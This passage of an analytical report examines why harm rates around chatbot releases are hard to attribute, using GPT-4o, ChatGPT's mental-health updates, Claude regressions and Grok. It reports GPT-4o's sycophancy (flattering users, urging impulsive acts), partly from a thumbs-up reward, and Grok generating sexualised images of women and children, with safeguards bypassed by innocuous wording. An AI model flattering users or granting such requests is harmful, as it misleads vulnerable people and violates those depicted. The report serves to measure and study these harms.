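|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −23% |
| Lowers it by 10 per cent | 90 | −31% |
| Raises it by 10 per cent | 110 | −15% |

Reports fall, on average, after a fix released at a peak, even if the fix makes the chatbot more dangerous. In the bias formula, the unrecorded factor U is the bad luck that produced the peak.

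The error is smaller if peaks tend to last. If half of the excess normally carried over into the next month, that month's count would average 115 and the fall after a useless fix would be 12 per cent. A longer baseline also reduces the error. If the analyst compares the month after the fix with the average of the peak and four ordinary months, the apparent fall is 6 per cent, and it disappears if the peak month is left out of the baseline.

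This problem is most likely with rare harms. A harm that averages four reports a month will have eight or more by chance in about one month in 20, and a company under public pressure might well respond to a doubling. If the average is 400, random variation alone will almost never produce 800.

A company may not be able to tell whether a rise in complaints reflects a real problem or chance. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating complaints about its coding tool in early March 2026 and at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The problem turned out to be real. But if Anthropic had shipped a useless change that month and complaints had then eased, the change could easily have been credited with the improvement.

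### Changes that ship with the model

A bundled change is one that a company ships with or near a model release, such as a new feature, safety filter or system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). Bundling is ordinary engineering practice. Anthropic adjusts the software around every new model because each behaves a little differently, and it began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before that model came out. Sometimes unrelated changes share a date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list two changes for 26 October 2026, the rollout of the model GPT-6.1 Terra and the end of new custom chatbots for many business customers.

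The model effect excludes every change bundled with the release, but the total effect includes changes that would not have happened without the new model. A prompt written to curb the new model's wordiness would not exist without that model, so its consequences count toward the total effect. The benefit of adding crisis hotline numbers does not count, because the company could have given them to users of the old model too.

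### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief lapse exposed a very large number of people.

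OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even if nothing else in the product had changed, it would be hard to attribute the resulting sycophancy to any one part of the update.

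OpenAI's automated tests before launch had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. An A/B test gives different versions to different users over the same period, which guards against most of the confounders discussed so far. But it can't detect a harm that nobody measures, and OpenAI was not tracking sycophancy in its launch tests. The company launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

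ChatGPT's memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation to another. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. If a model is more sycophantic towards people who use memory, its average effect depends on how many people use it, and a later change to the feature could alter the harm rate even if the model stays the same.

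The recovery also involved more than one change. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the damage quickly, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, users had the old model, the new one, the new one with a revised prompt, and the old one again. A weekly count of complaints would not separate these stages. The prompt, the rollback and fading public interest could all have contributed to a fall in complaints the following week.

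### OpenAI's 65 to 80 per cent

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that undesired responses had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent across several areas of mental health. An undesired response is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, whether or not it leads to harm.

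OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence. It estimated how much undesired responses fell in real conversations, which it calls production traffic. It also ran automated tests on conversations chosen to be difficult, and it asked clinicians to compare the new model's answers in difficult conversations with those of GPT-4o, an older model. The table shows the automated scores converted into shares of undesired responses.

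| Area | Estimated fall in production traffic | Undesired responses in automated hard tests, August and October models | Fall in clinicians' hard tests, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 73% → 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% → 3% | 42% |

The production estimates are closer to what users experienced, but they do not isolate the model's effect. Alongside the update, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI attributes the self-harm figure to "additional safeguards and the improved model."

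Re-routing alone can lower the rate of bad answers. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 sensitive messages. The older one answers 20 per cent of them badly and the newer one 10 per cent, which makes 300 bad answers in total. The company then sends half of the older model's messages to the newer one. The older model now gives 100 bad answers and the newer one 150, or 250 in total. The overall rate has fallen from 15 to 12.5 per cent, although neither model has improved. An analyst who counted only the newer model's bad answers would see a 50 per cent increase.

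The model update and the change in routing are hard to separate by date. By 28 September, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, had said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models between messages, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). A week later, OpenAI announced the model update and the routing of sensitive chats to GPT-5 Instant in the same post, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*.

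The hard tests give cleaner evidence about the model, because hotlines and break reminders do not affect its scores on a fixed set of conversations. But the tests do not measure ordinary risk, as OpenAI cautions in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually score better on cases chosen because earlier models failed them, even if it has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976. The largest gain in the 11 older categories was from 0.785 to 0.910, and the score for extremism fell slightly. OpenAI had trained the update specifically for sensitive conversations, so much of the difference is probably real improvement, but it is impossible to tell how much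 from the scores.

The tests are good evidence that the October model handled difficult conversations better than its predecessor, but they do not show that the model alone would have cut undesired responses in everyday use by 65 per cent.

OpenAI also warns that its estimates of how many users show signs of distress may change materially as its definitions and methods improve and as "our user population's behavior changes". The same caution applies to the 65 to 80 per cent, because the mix of conversations may also have changed. If people described their distress more openly in October than in August, for example, the model's task would have been easier.

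In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) similarly announced new training together with safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. With the updates combined, safe responses improved by 39 per cent in hard suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. For ordinary chats, OpenAI compared answers with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in what users preferred. The same comparison on the hard cases would show how much the summaries contributed.

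### Claude's bad weeks

Anthropic's accounts of two episodes in 2025 and 2026 show in detail how a product can get worse while the model stays the same, although they concern the quality of its Claude models' answers rather than harm.

In August and early September 2025 users complained that Claude had deteriorated, and some accused Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. The company denied this and traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers corrupted some answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares a program to run on particular chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three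 kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so the complaints did not indicate a single cause.

The dates did not help identify the cause either, because several changes overlapped. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August, while another ran from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's head of reliability also acknowledged capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Meanwhile, OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5, which Willison (2025) considered the first rival to feel competitive with Claude for some work. Anyone who saw only the rise in complaints could have explained it without a bug, by blaming a worse Claude model or higher expectations set by GPT-5.

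In the spring of 2026 users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic found three separate causes.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
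| A system prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic had lowered it because long waits could make the program appear frozen. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments kept the company's testers from noticing it. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

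Only the third change coincided with a model release. Anthropic shipped the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after several weeks of tests had found no problem. It later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new model did not cause the drop, but anyone judging Opus 4.7 by its first four days in Claude Code would have attributed it to the model. Opus 4.7 also now defaults to a higher reasoning effort than Opus 4.6, so people who compare the two in Claude Code with default settings are also comparing two effort levels.

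The changes did not affect developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, which lets other software connect to them directly. If complaints had risen in Claude Code but not among those developers, that difference would have suggested a problem with the product rather than the model. Because the API was unaffected, a standard test of the model through it would have missed the problem.

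### Updates without a date

Every method so far assumes that the analyst knows when the model changed. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch, all released under the same name. An analyst who recorded only the launch of each named model would have treated GPT-4o as unchanged throughout that year.

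Routing makes a model's release date even harder to define. ChatGPT can switch models from one message to the next, so two people using it on the same day may get answers from different models. During a gradual rollout, like the one for GPT-4o, only some users have the new version.

Analysts can credit or blame the wrong release when the date of an update is missing. Suppose a chatbot draws 100 reports a week for four weeks. A silent update then halves the harm rate, and the count falls to 50 a week for the next four weeks. The company then launches an equally safe model under a new name, and the count stays at 50 for another eight weeks. An analyst who knows only about the launch will compare an average of 75 reports a week before it with 50 after it, and credit the new model with a one-third fall in harm.

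## How much can new users, new uses and viral prompts move harm rates?

A chatbot's users and the things they ask can change in the same weeks as a model update, even when the company announces the update's exact date. In the omitted variable bias formula, the error depends on how much each of these changed from before the update to after it, and how strongly each affects harm.

If the number of users doubles and their habits stay the same, the number of harmful conversations also doubles. The resulting error depends only on how fast the number of users grows. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a total of 1.2 billion for late September 2026. That is growth of about 0.8 per cent a week. When an analyst compares the eight weeks before a release with the eight weeks after it, growth at that pace raises the count of harmful conversations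 by about 7 per cent (1.5^(8/51) ≈ 1.066). An error of that size could hide a small improvement, but not a halving of the harm rate. At ChatGPT's faster pace in 2025, the error would have been about 17 per cent.

Newer products can grow much faster. If an audience doubles every month, a release that changes nothing will appear to multiply incidents by 3.6 in the same comparison.

An analyst can correct for user growth if the company publishes user numbers. Changes in what users talk about are harder to correct for, because companies seldom publish monthly data on them.

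### How risk differs by topic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the risk of a conversation depends on its topic. The risk it studied was "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation will lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the AI confirms a user's belief in a government plot or writes every message the user sends to a partner. The study mostly counted potential rather than harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

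The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model set aside plainly irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding help, and kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

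About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5 per cent of those on society and culture and on healthcare and wellness. The share was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

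No release can explain the gaps between topics, because all the conversations took place in the same eight days and about 60 per cent of them used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gaps are large enough for a modest change in the traffic mix to look like a change in the model. Suppose that 8 per cent of personal conversations and 1 per cent of all others are harmful, and that personal conversations grow from 5 to 10 per cent of traffic:

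before: 5% × 8% + 95% × 1% = 1.35%

after: 10% × 8% + 90% × 1% = 1.70%

The overall harm rate has risen by 26 per cent, although the model answers every question as it did before. Dividing by the number of conversations does not remove the increase, because these figures are already rates.

A change in the mix can also make a release look better than it is. Suppose this chatbot now has a million conversations a month, of which 17,000 are harmful. A new model that appeals to programmers brings in another million conversations, all about code, of which 1 per cent are harmful. The harm rate drops from 1.70 back to 1.35 per cent, a fall of 21 per cent, while the number of harmful conversations rises to 27,000.

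### Claude's riskier year

These examples assume that the mix shifts around a release. Sharma and colleagues needed older conversations to see how risk had changed over time, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. It keeps conversations longer if users rated them thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the researchers ran the same classifiers on 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025.

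The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so an analyst with only the release dates and the totals would probably have attributed the rise to the new models.

Each of the six riskiest topics also made up a growing share of the rated interactions, while the share for software development fell. This shift accounts for only part of the rise, because the rates within the six topics went up too.

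A rising rate within a topic is still weak evidence against the model. "Relationships" covers both a birthday message to a cousin and advice about an abusive partner, so the mix of requests can shift within a topic as well as between topics. Of the risk factors the researchers tracked, vulnerability, meaning signs that the user was in distress, isolated or in crisis, rose most steeply. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4 per cent of rated interactions by November 2025. Vulnerability describes the user rather than Claude's answers, although a warmer model might encourage people to reveal more. Sharma and colleagues think it more plausible that users had grown more comfortable talking about their problems, or that different people were now rating conversations, than that people's lives had become steadily worse over the year.

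The timing also suggests that worse answers from the model don't fully explain the increase. A model that gives worse answers to the same questions does so from its first day, so the harm rate should jump when users switch to it. The observed rate rose over several months, which looks more like a gradual change in users or their habits. The release may still have contributed to that change by gradually attracting different users or leading existing ones to confide more, which would count towards its total effect.

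In the same data, the mix of topics and the rates within them changed together, so an analyst could not easily separate the two by date. In months when mental health and psychology made up more of the rated interactions, the rate of disempowerment potential within that topic was also higher (correlation 0.92). For software development the correlation was −0.92, but since its share was falling, this implies that its rate was rising too. The researchers considered whether users might prefer disempowering conversations and come back for more, but acknowledged that other factors could produce the same pattern. One such factor is time, because any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will have a correlation close to 1, even if neither affects the other.

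### Who presses the thumb

Rated conversations add a selection problem, because people who rate conversations are not typical users and their reasons for doing so can change. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.6 per cent in November 2025. One possible reason is that better models make fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people complain about broken code. Other conversations, including risky ones, would then make up a larger share of those rated.

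This effect is probably small. At the October 2024 rate, 1,000 rated conversations would include 757 with a thumbs-up and 243 with a thumbs-down. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 are risky, or 3.0 per cent. Removing complaints about plain mistakes until the positive share reaches 83.6 per cent would leave about 905 conversations. If none of the removed complaints was risky, the risky share would rise to 3.3 per cent, a relative increase of about 10 per cent, with no additional risky conversations.

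A change in which users rate their conversations could have a much larger effect, and researchers could not detect it from the ratings alone. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If satisfied users became more likely to rate, more of these conversations would enter the data. The December sample does not have this problem, because the researchers drew it at random from ordinary traffic, but it covers only one week, so it cannot show a trend.

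### New uses of ChatGPT

Less public evidence exists on how ChatGPT's traffic mix has changed, and most of it comes from surveys. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. Of those adults, 72 per cent had used ChatGPT. In an October 2025 survey, 35 per cent of adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. In a spring 2025 survey, 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12 per cent did so for emotional support.

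The doubling in health use does not show that health makes up a larger share of ChatGPT use, because the weekly audience also grew, from 140 million to 300 million during 2024, and then nearly tripled during 2025. If health's share did grow, and health conversations are as risky on ChatGPT as on Claude, the effect on harm rates could be large. Other uses may have grown faster, however, which would have made the mix safer. The surveys on mental health and companions show that sensitive uses are common, but without earlier figures they cannot show whether those uses are spreading.

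### The self-harm estimate under pressure

Mengesha and colleagues had no data on the mix, so they had to assume that it stayed constant. On that assumption, they estimated that harmful responses about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the harm rate fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled the number up to cover all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and counted 18 per cent of the result as American. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of users had a conversation about self-harm each week. With an average of roughly 155 million weekly users in 2025, that comes to 155 million × 0.15% × 52, or about 12 million conversations that year.

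OpenAI published the 0.15 per cent figure once, in October 2025, and only for ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every week of both years and to every chatbot, so exposure in their estimate tripled only because the number of users did. If newer users raise the subject more often than earlier ones did, or if people have become more open about it, the share in 2024 was lower. The table shows how the results would change.

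| Assumed weekly share in 2024 | Harmful responses in 2024 | Growth in harmful responses by 2025 | Harm rate per self-harm conversation | Change in harmful responses per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 2.4 million | 1.7-fold | 60% → 33% | −44% |
| 0.10% | 1.6 million | 2.5-fold | 60% → 33% | −17% |
| 0.075% | 1.2 million | 3.3-fold | 60% → 33% | +11% |

The harm rate per self-harm conversation is the same in every row because the weekly share multiplies both the harmful responses and the conversations, so it cancels out. The paper's simulation may therefore exaggerate this part of the uncertainty, since it varied harm and exposure independently even though the harm estimate is calculated from the exposure estimate. But the paper's broader conclusion that chatbots are becoming safer per use depends on the 0.15 per cent share. If the share in 2024 was below about 0.083 per cent, the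 average user was more likely to receive a harmful response in 2025 than in 2024.

The user total of 243 million is also too high to be a count of people, since it equals about 70 per cent of the US population, children included. Many people use more than one chatbot and would be counted more than once. In the health survey, 72 per cent of those who had asked a chatbot for health information had used ChatGPT and 47 per cent had used Gemini, which adds up to well over 100 per cent. If using several chatbots has become more common, the tripling of exposure is also an overestimate, but this error too cancels out of the harm rate.

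Response quality does not cancel out, because the trend depends on how much each model improved on the one before it. The estimate takes its shares of bad responses, which fall from 60 to 8 per cent during 2025, from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests. If every model responded badly only a fifth as often in ordinary conversations as in those tests, the totals would shrink to about 0.5 million and 0.8 million, but the trend would stay the same.

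The assumed improvement may be too large. A drop from 60 to 8 per cent is a fall of 87 per cent, whereas the clinicians who compared answers for OpenAI found 52 per cent fewer undesired ones from the October model than from GPT-4o. With the clinicians' figure, the October model would have responded badly about 29 per cent of the time. The harm rate for 2025 would then be between 42 and 49 per cent, depending on whether the August model was as good as the October one or no better than GPT-4o. There would be between 5.1 and 5.8 million harmful responses instead of 4 million. The harm rate would still fall from 2024 to 2025, but by a fifth to a third rather than almost half.

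All of this is about ChatGPT. As its share of chatbot users shrank, the estimate relied more on the assumption that rival products behave the same way. Google, whose Gemini is the second-largest chatbot, had released no comparable figure by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI may well have higher harm rates, since their developers design them to agree with users and they are popular with teenagers.

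### Grok and the bikini prompts

User numbers and topics usually shift over months, but a viral prompt can multiply one kind of harm in a few days. This happened with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the winter of 2025–26. Besides its own app and website, Grok has a public account on X. Users who mention @Grok in a post can ask it to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December, large numbers of people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis.

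The official timeline in the table comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The date of Musk's posts comes from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About April 2025 | Users can ask @Grok to edit images |
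| July 2025 | A new image model keeps faces closer to the original photograph |
| 23–24 December | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures across X |
| 28 December | X and xAI begin to investigate sexualised images |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 8 January 2026 | Only paying users can create images through @Grok; xAI blocks requests to sexualise identifiable people |
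| 14 January | xAI extends the block to Grok's other versions |

Conger and colleagues found that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them. The daily average rose 14-fold, from about 35,000 to 490,000. The errors of 7 per cent from ChatGPT's growth and 26 per cent from the invented change in topics are small by comparison.

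The number of sexualised images is less certain. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million. Its definition included men and children too, and counted swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, random sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

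We do not know whether the harm rate, meaning here the share of images that were sexualised, rose along with the 14-fold rise in images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, but those dates include the first two days of the surge. If 41 per cent of images were already sexualised before Musk's posts, the same share as afterwards, the number of sexualised images also rose 14-fold. If the earlier share was 10 per cent, that number rose 58-fold.

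Other counts from the same weeks differ by factors of ten. The detection company Copyleaks estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, or 60 an hour. Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes on a Friday in early January, or about 600 an hour, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*. The researcher Genevieve Oh found 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a full day, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported. A briefing by Indicator then misreported her figure as 6,700 in 24 hours. Using the Copyleaks figure as "before" and Oh's as "after" would suggest a 100-fold increase in under a week. Some of the spread between the counts reflects the growth of the trend, but much of it reflects what each group could see and chose to count.

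The episode hardly changes the incident count in a database built from news stories. The OECD's monitor has entries such as *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Both describe the same 3 million images, so the monitor counts the episode twice while undercounting the images by millions.

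### What the restrictions achieved

By 13–14 January, the share of @Grok images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The number of images must have fallen too, because AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that verified users made 22 per cent of them before the restriction to paying users and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, @Grok was posting 78 per cent fewer images in total and about 96 per cent fewer of people in minimal attire. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by only about half, but did not make clear which total had halved.

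The paywall and the block on sexualised requests began on the same day, and viral trends fade on their own, so we can't tell from the falling numbers which of the three was responsible. A better test of the block is how Grok responded to the requests it still received, because that doesn't depend on how many people were asking. Conger and colleagues found that after X tightened its rules again in mid-January, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it did put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

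The public images also make the situation look better than it was. xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended its block to Grok's app and website on 14 January, yet both Conger and colleagues and AI Forensics reported the following week that people could still make sexual images there. Some users may have moved to the app and website, where researchers could not count what they made.

### Was the trend a confounder?

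Much of the early coverage tied the images to the new button. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes a deluge of complaints after the button's rollout, and Digital Camera World says the feature sparked the trend. On this account, the button led people to edit strangers' photographs, and they copied one another's prompts. The trend is then a mediator, and the resulting harm belongs in the total effect of the release.

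It is hard to attribute the whole increase to the button. Clicking it took users to Grok's own website, where they could edit a picture and then post it on X themselves, whereas the @Grok account posted the 4.4 million images in reply to written requests. Users had been able to make those requests since about April, and Digital Camera World reports that an investigation in May 2025 had already found Grok publicly granting ones such as "remove her clothes". The button had been available for about seven of the nine days before Musk's posts. Even if @Grok made all 311,762 of its earlier images in those seven days, it averaged about 45,000 a day, an eleventh of the later rate.

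That comparison depends on the release date, which is disputed. The Independent reports that users first saw the feature on 29 December. If so, the button came out only two days before Musk's posts, and their effects are almost impossible to separate. The Commissioner's date is more credible because it comes from an investigation in which both companies gave evidence.

The trend is a confounder to the extent that it would have happened without the button. Musk's posts are the most obvious alternative trigger, but they are hard to classify. He controls the company that makes Grok, so a regulator could reasonably treat them as promotion of the feature and include their consequences in the total effect of the launch. X was also unusually busy. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history, without mentioning the images.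 Heavier traffic would have brought more requests of every kind, but a 14-fold jump in nine days is far more than a busy week could produce on an established network, and some of the traffic may have come from people who wanted to see or make the pictures.

Whatever set off the trend, it could cause this harm only because Grok granted the requests. In that sense, the trend was what statisticians call an effect modifier, a condition under which an existing weakness became very damaging.

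| | Chatbot grants 90% of requests | Chatbot grants 5% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 10,000 requests | 9,000 images | 500 images |
| Viral day, 300,000 requests | 270,000 images | 15,000 images |

Stricter safeguards cut the number of images by 94 per cent on either day, so the model effect on the log scale of the bias formula is the same with or without the trend. But the safeguards prevent 8,500 images on the ordinary day and 255,000 on the viral one. A developer who tested the chatbot on a fixed set of requests would measure the 94 per cent correctly but could not tell from that test how many people a failure could hurt.

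Grok's safeguards had also changed. After the report in May 2025, Grok began to refuse requests to undress people, but by late December it was granting them in huge numbers. X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", but AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts were enough. If that is right, the safeguards either weakened on some unrecorded date between May and December or had never covered most of these requests, and the button would have caused neither.

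The most likely explanation is a long-standing weakness combined with a sudden burst of requests. The button contributed to that burst, and Musk's posts probably contributed more. If the button had been removed, people could still have made the same requests to @Grok in writing. The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The ban targets the capability itself, so its success does not depend on anyone predicting the next trend. xAI had not predicted this one. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk in its privacy assessment, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI had not considered in the assessment that a large number of users might make them.

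## How much do news coverage and detection move the number of reports?

Millions of sexualised Grok images led to only a handful of entries in public incident databases, because those databases collect news stories about harm rather than individual harms. The number of entries depends on what journalists cover and what the databases' editors find. Companies' counts from their own logs also depend on what their filters and reviewers catch. These factors are all part of reporting propensity, which can change tenfold or more within a year or two.

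### How the two public databases find cases

Anyone can submit a news article or other public report about an AI harm to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review each submission and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that editors require only a plausible argument that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In the data downloaded for the paper in March 2025, each incident had between 1 and 58 reports. Most contributors had submitted a single report, but a handful had submitted hundreds, so the size of the database depends heavily on how much time a few people spend on it. The most active contributors were current or former editors.

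One of those editors, Daniel Atherton, publishes a round-up every three months. The incident numbers in the round-ups, and the number 1828 that the AI Incident Database had reached by mid-November 2026, give these totals:

| Period in which editors assigned the numbers | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
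| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 |

The pace rose from about 34 a month to about 60 in a year. A chart of these totals would show a steep rise around a major launch, OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, even though the totals follow the order in which editors worked rather than when harm occurred. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against reading the clusters in the May to July batch as measures of how often harm happened. After seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press and worked backwards in time. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase from the previous three months.

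Yearly totals by date of event also change because editors keep adding older events, so a later count will usually be higher. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025 in the same database. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton said the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

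The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Another model compares each new event with similar ones already in the monitor and merges those that match.

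The software merges articles into an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. In early October 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AIM* had two entries about the same deepfake video of an Indian actress and three about one wave of hacking attacks on South Korean financial companies. It also listed as a hazard a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned about superintelligence.

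The monitor's daily rate is hard to establish. According to Help Net Security, its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, or about 14 a day. The methodology page gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The running total rose from about 17,048 when the newest entry on the OECD site was dated 16 September 2026 to about 18,100 when the newest was dated 4 October, or about 58 a day. Some of those additions may be old events. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier records with the new method, so counts for earlier periods are still changing.

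### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD's team tries to correct for growing press attention by dividing incidents and hazards by all AI-related events in the news. It has found that incidents are rising in number but stable as a share of AI-related events. But according to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news.

If newspapers publish twice as much about AI of every kind, the number of reported incidents doubles, but the ratio of incident reports to all AI coverage stays the same. A stable ratio therefore does not support the claim that AI news has become more dominated by harm, even if the number of reported incidents has risen.

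The share of AI news that reports incidents does not measure the harm rate, because its denominator is news coverage rather than use. Product reviews, funding rounds and election speeches about AI enlarge that denominator, though none of them is an opportunity for harm. If use of AI and business coverage of it both doubled and harm per use did not change, the share would stay the same while twice as many people were hurt.

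The ratio is especially unreliable around a release, because the launch itself generates news. Suppose there are normally 1,000 AI events a day, of which 10 are incidents, and a major launch adds 250 events a day about reviews, share prices and rival products. The share of incidents falls from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, so the new model appears to have cut harm by a fifth even though there are still 10 incidents a day.

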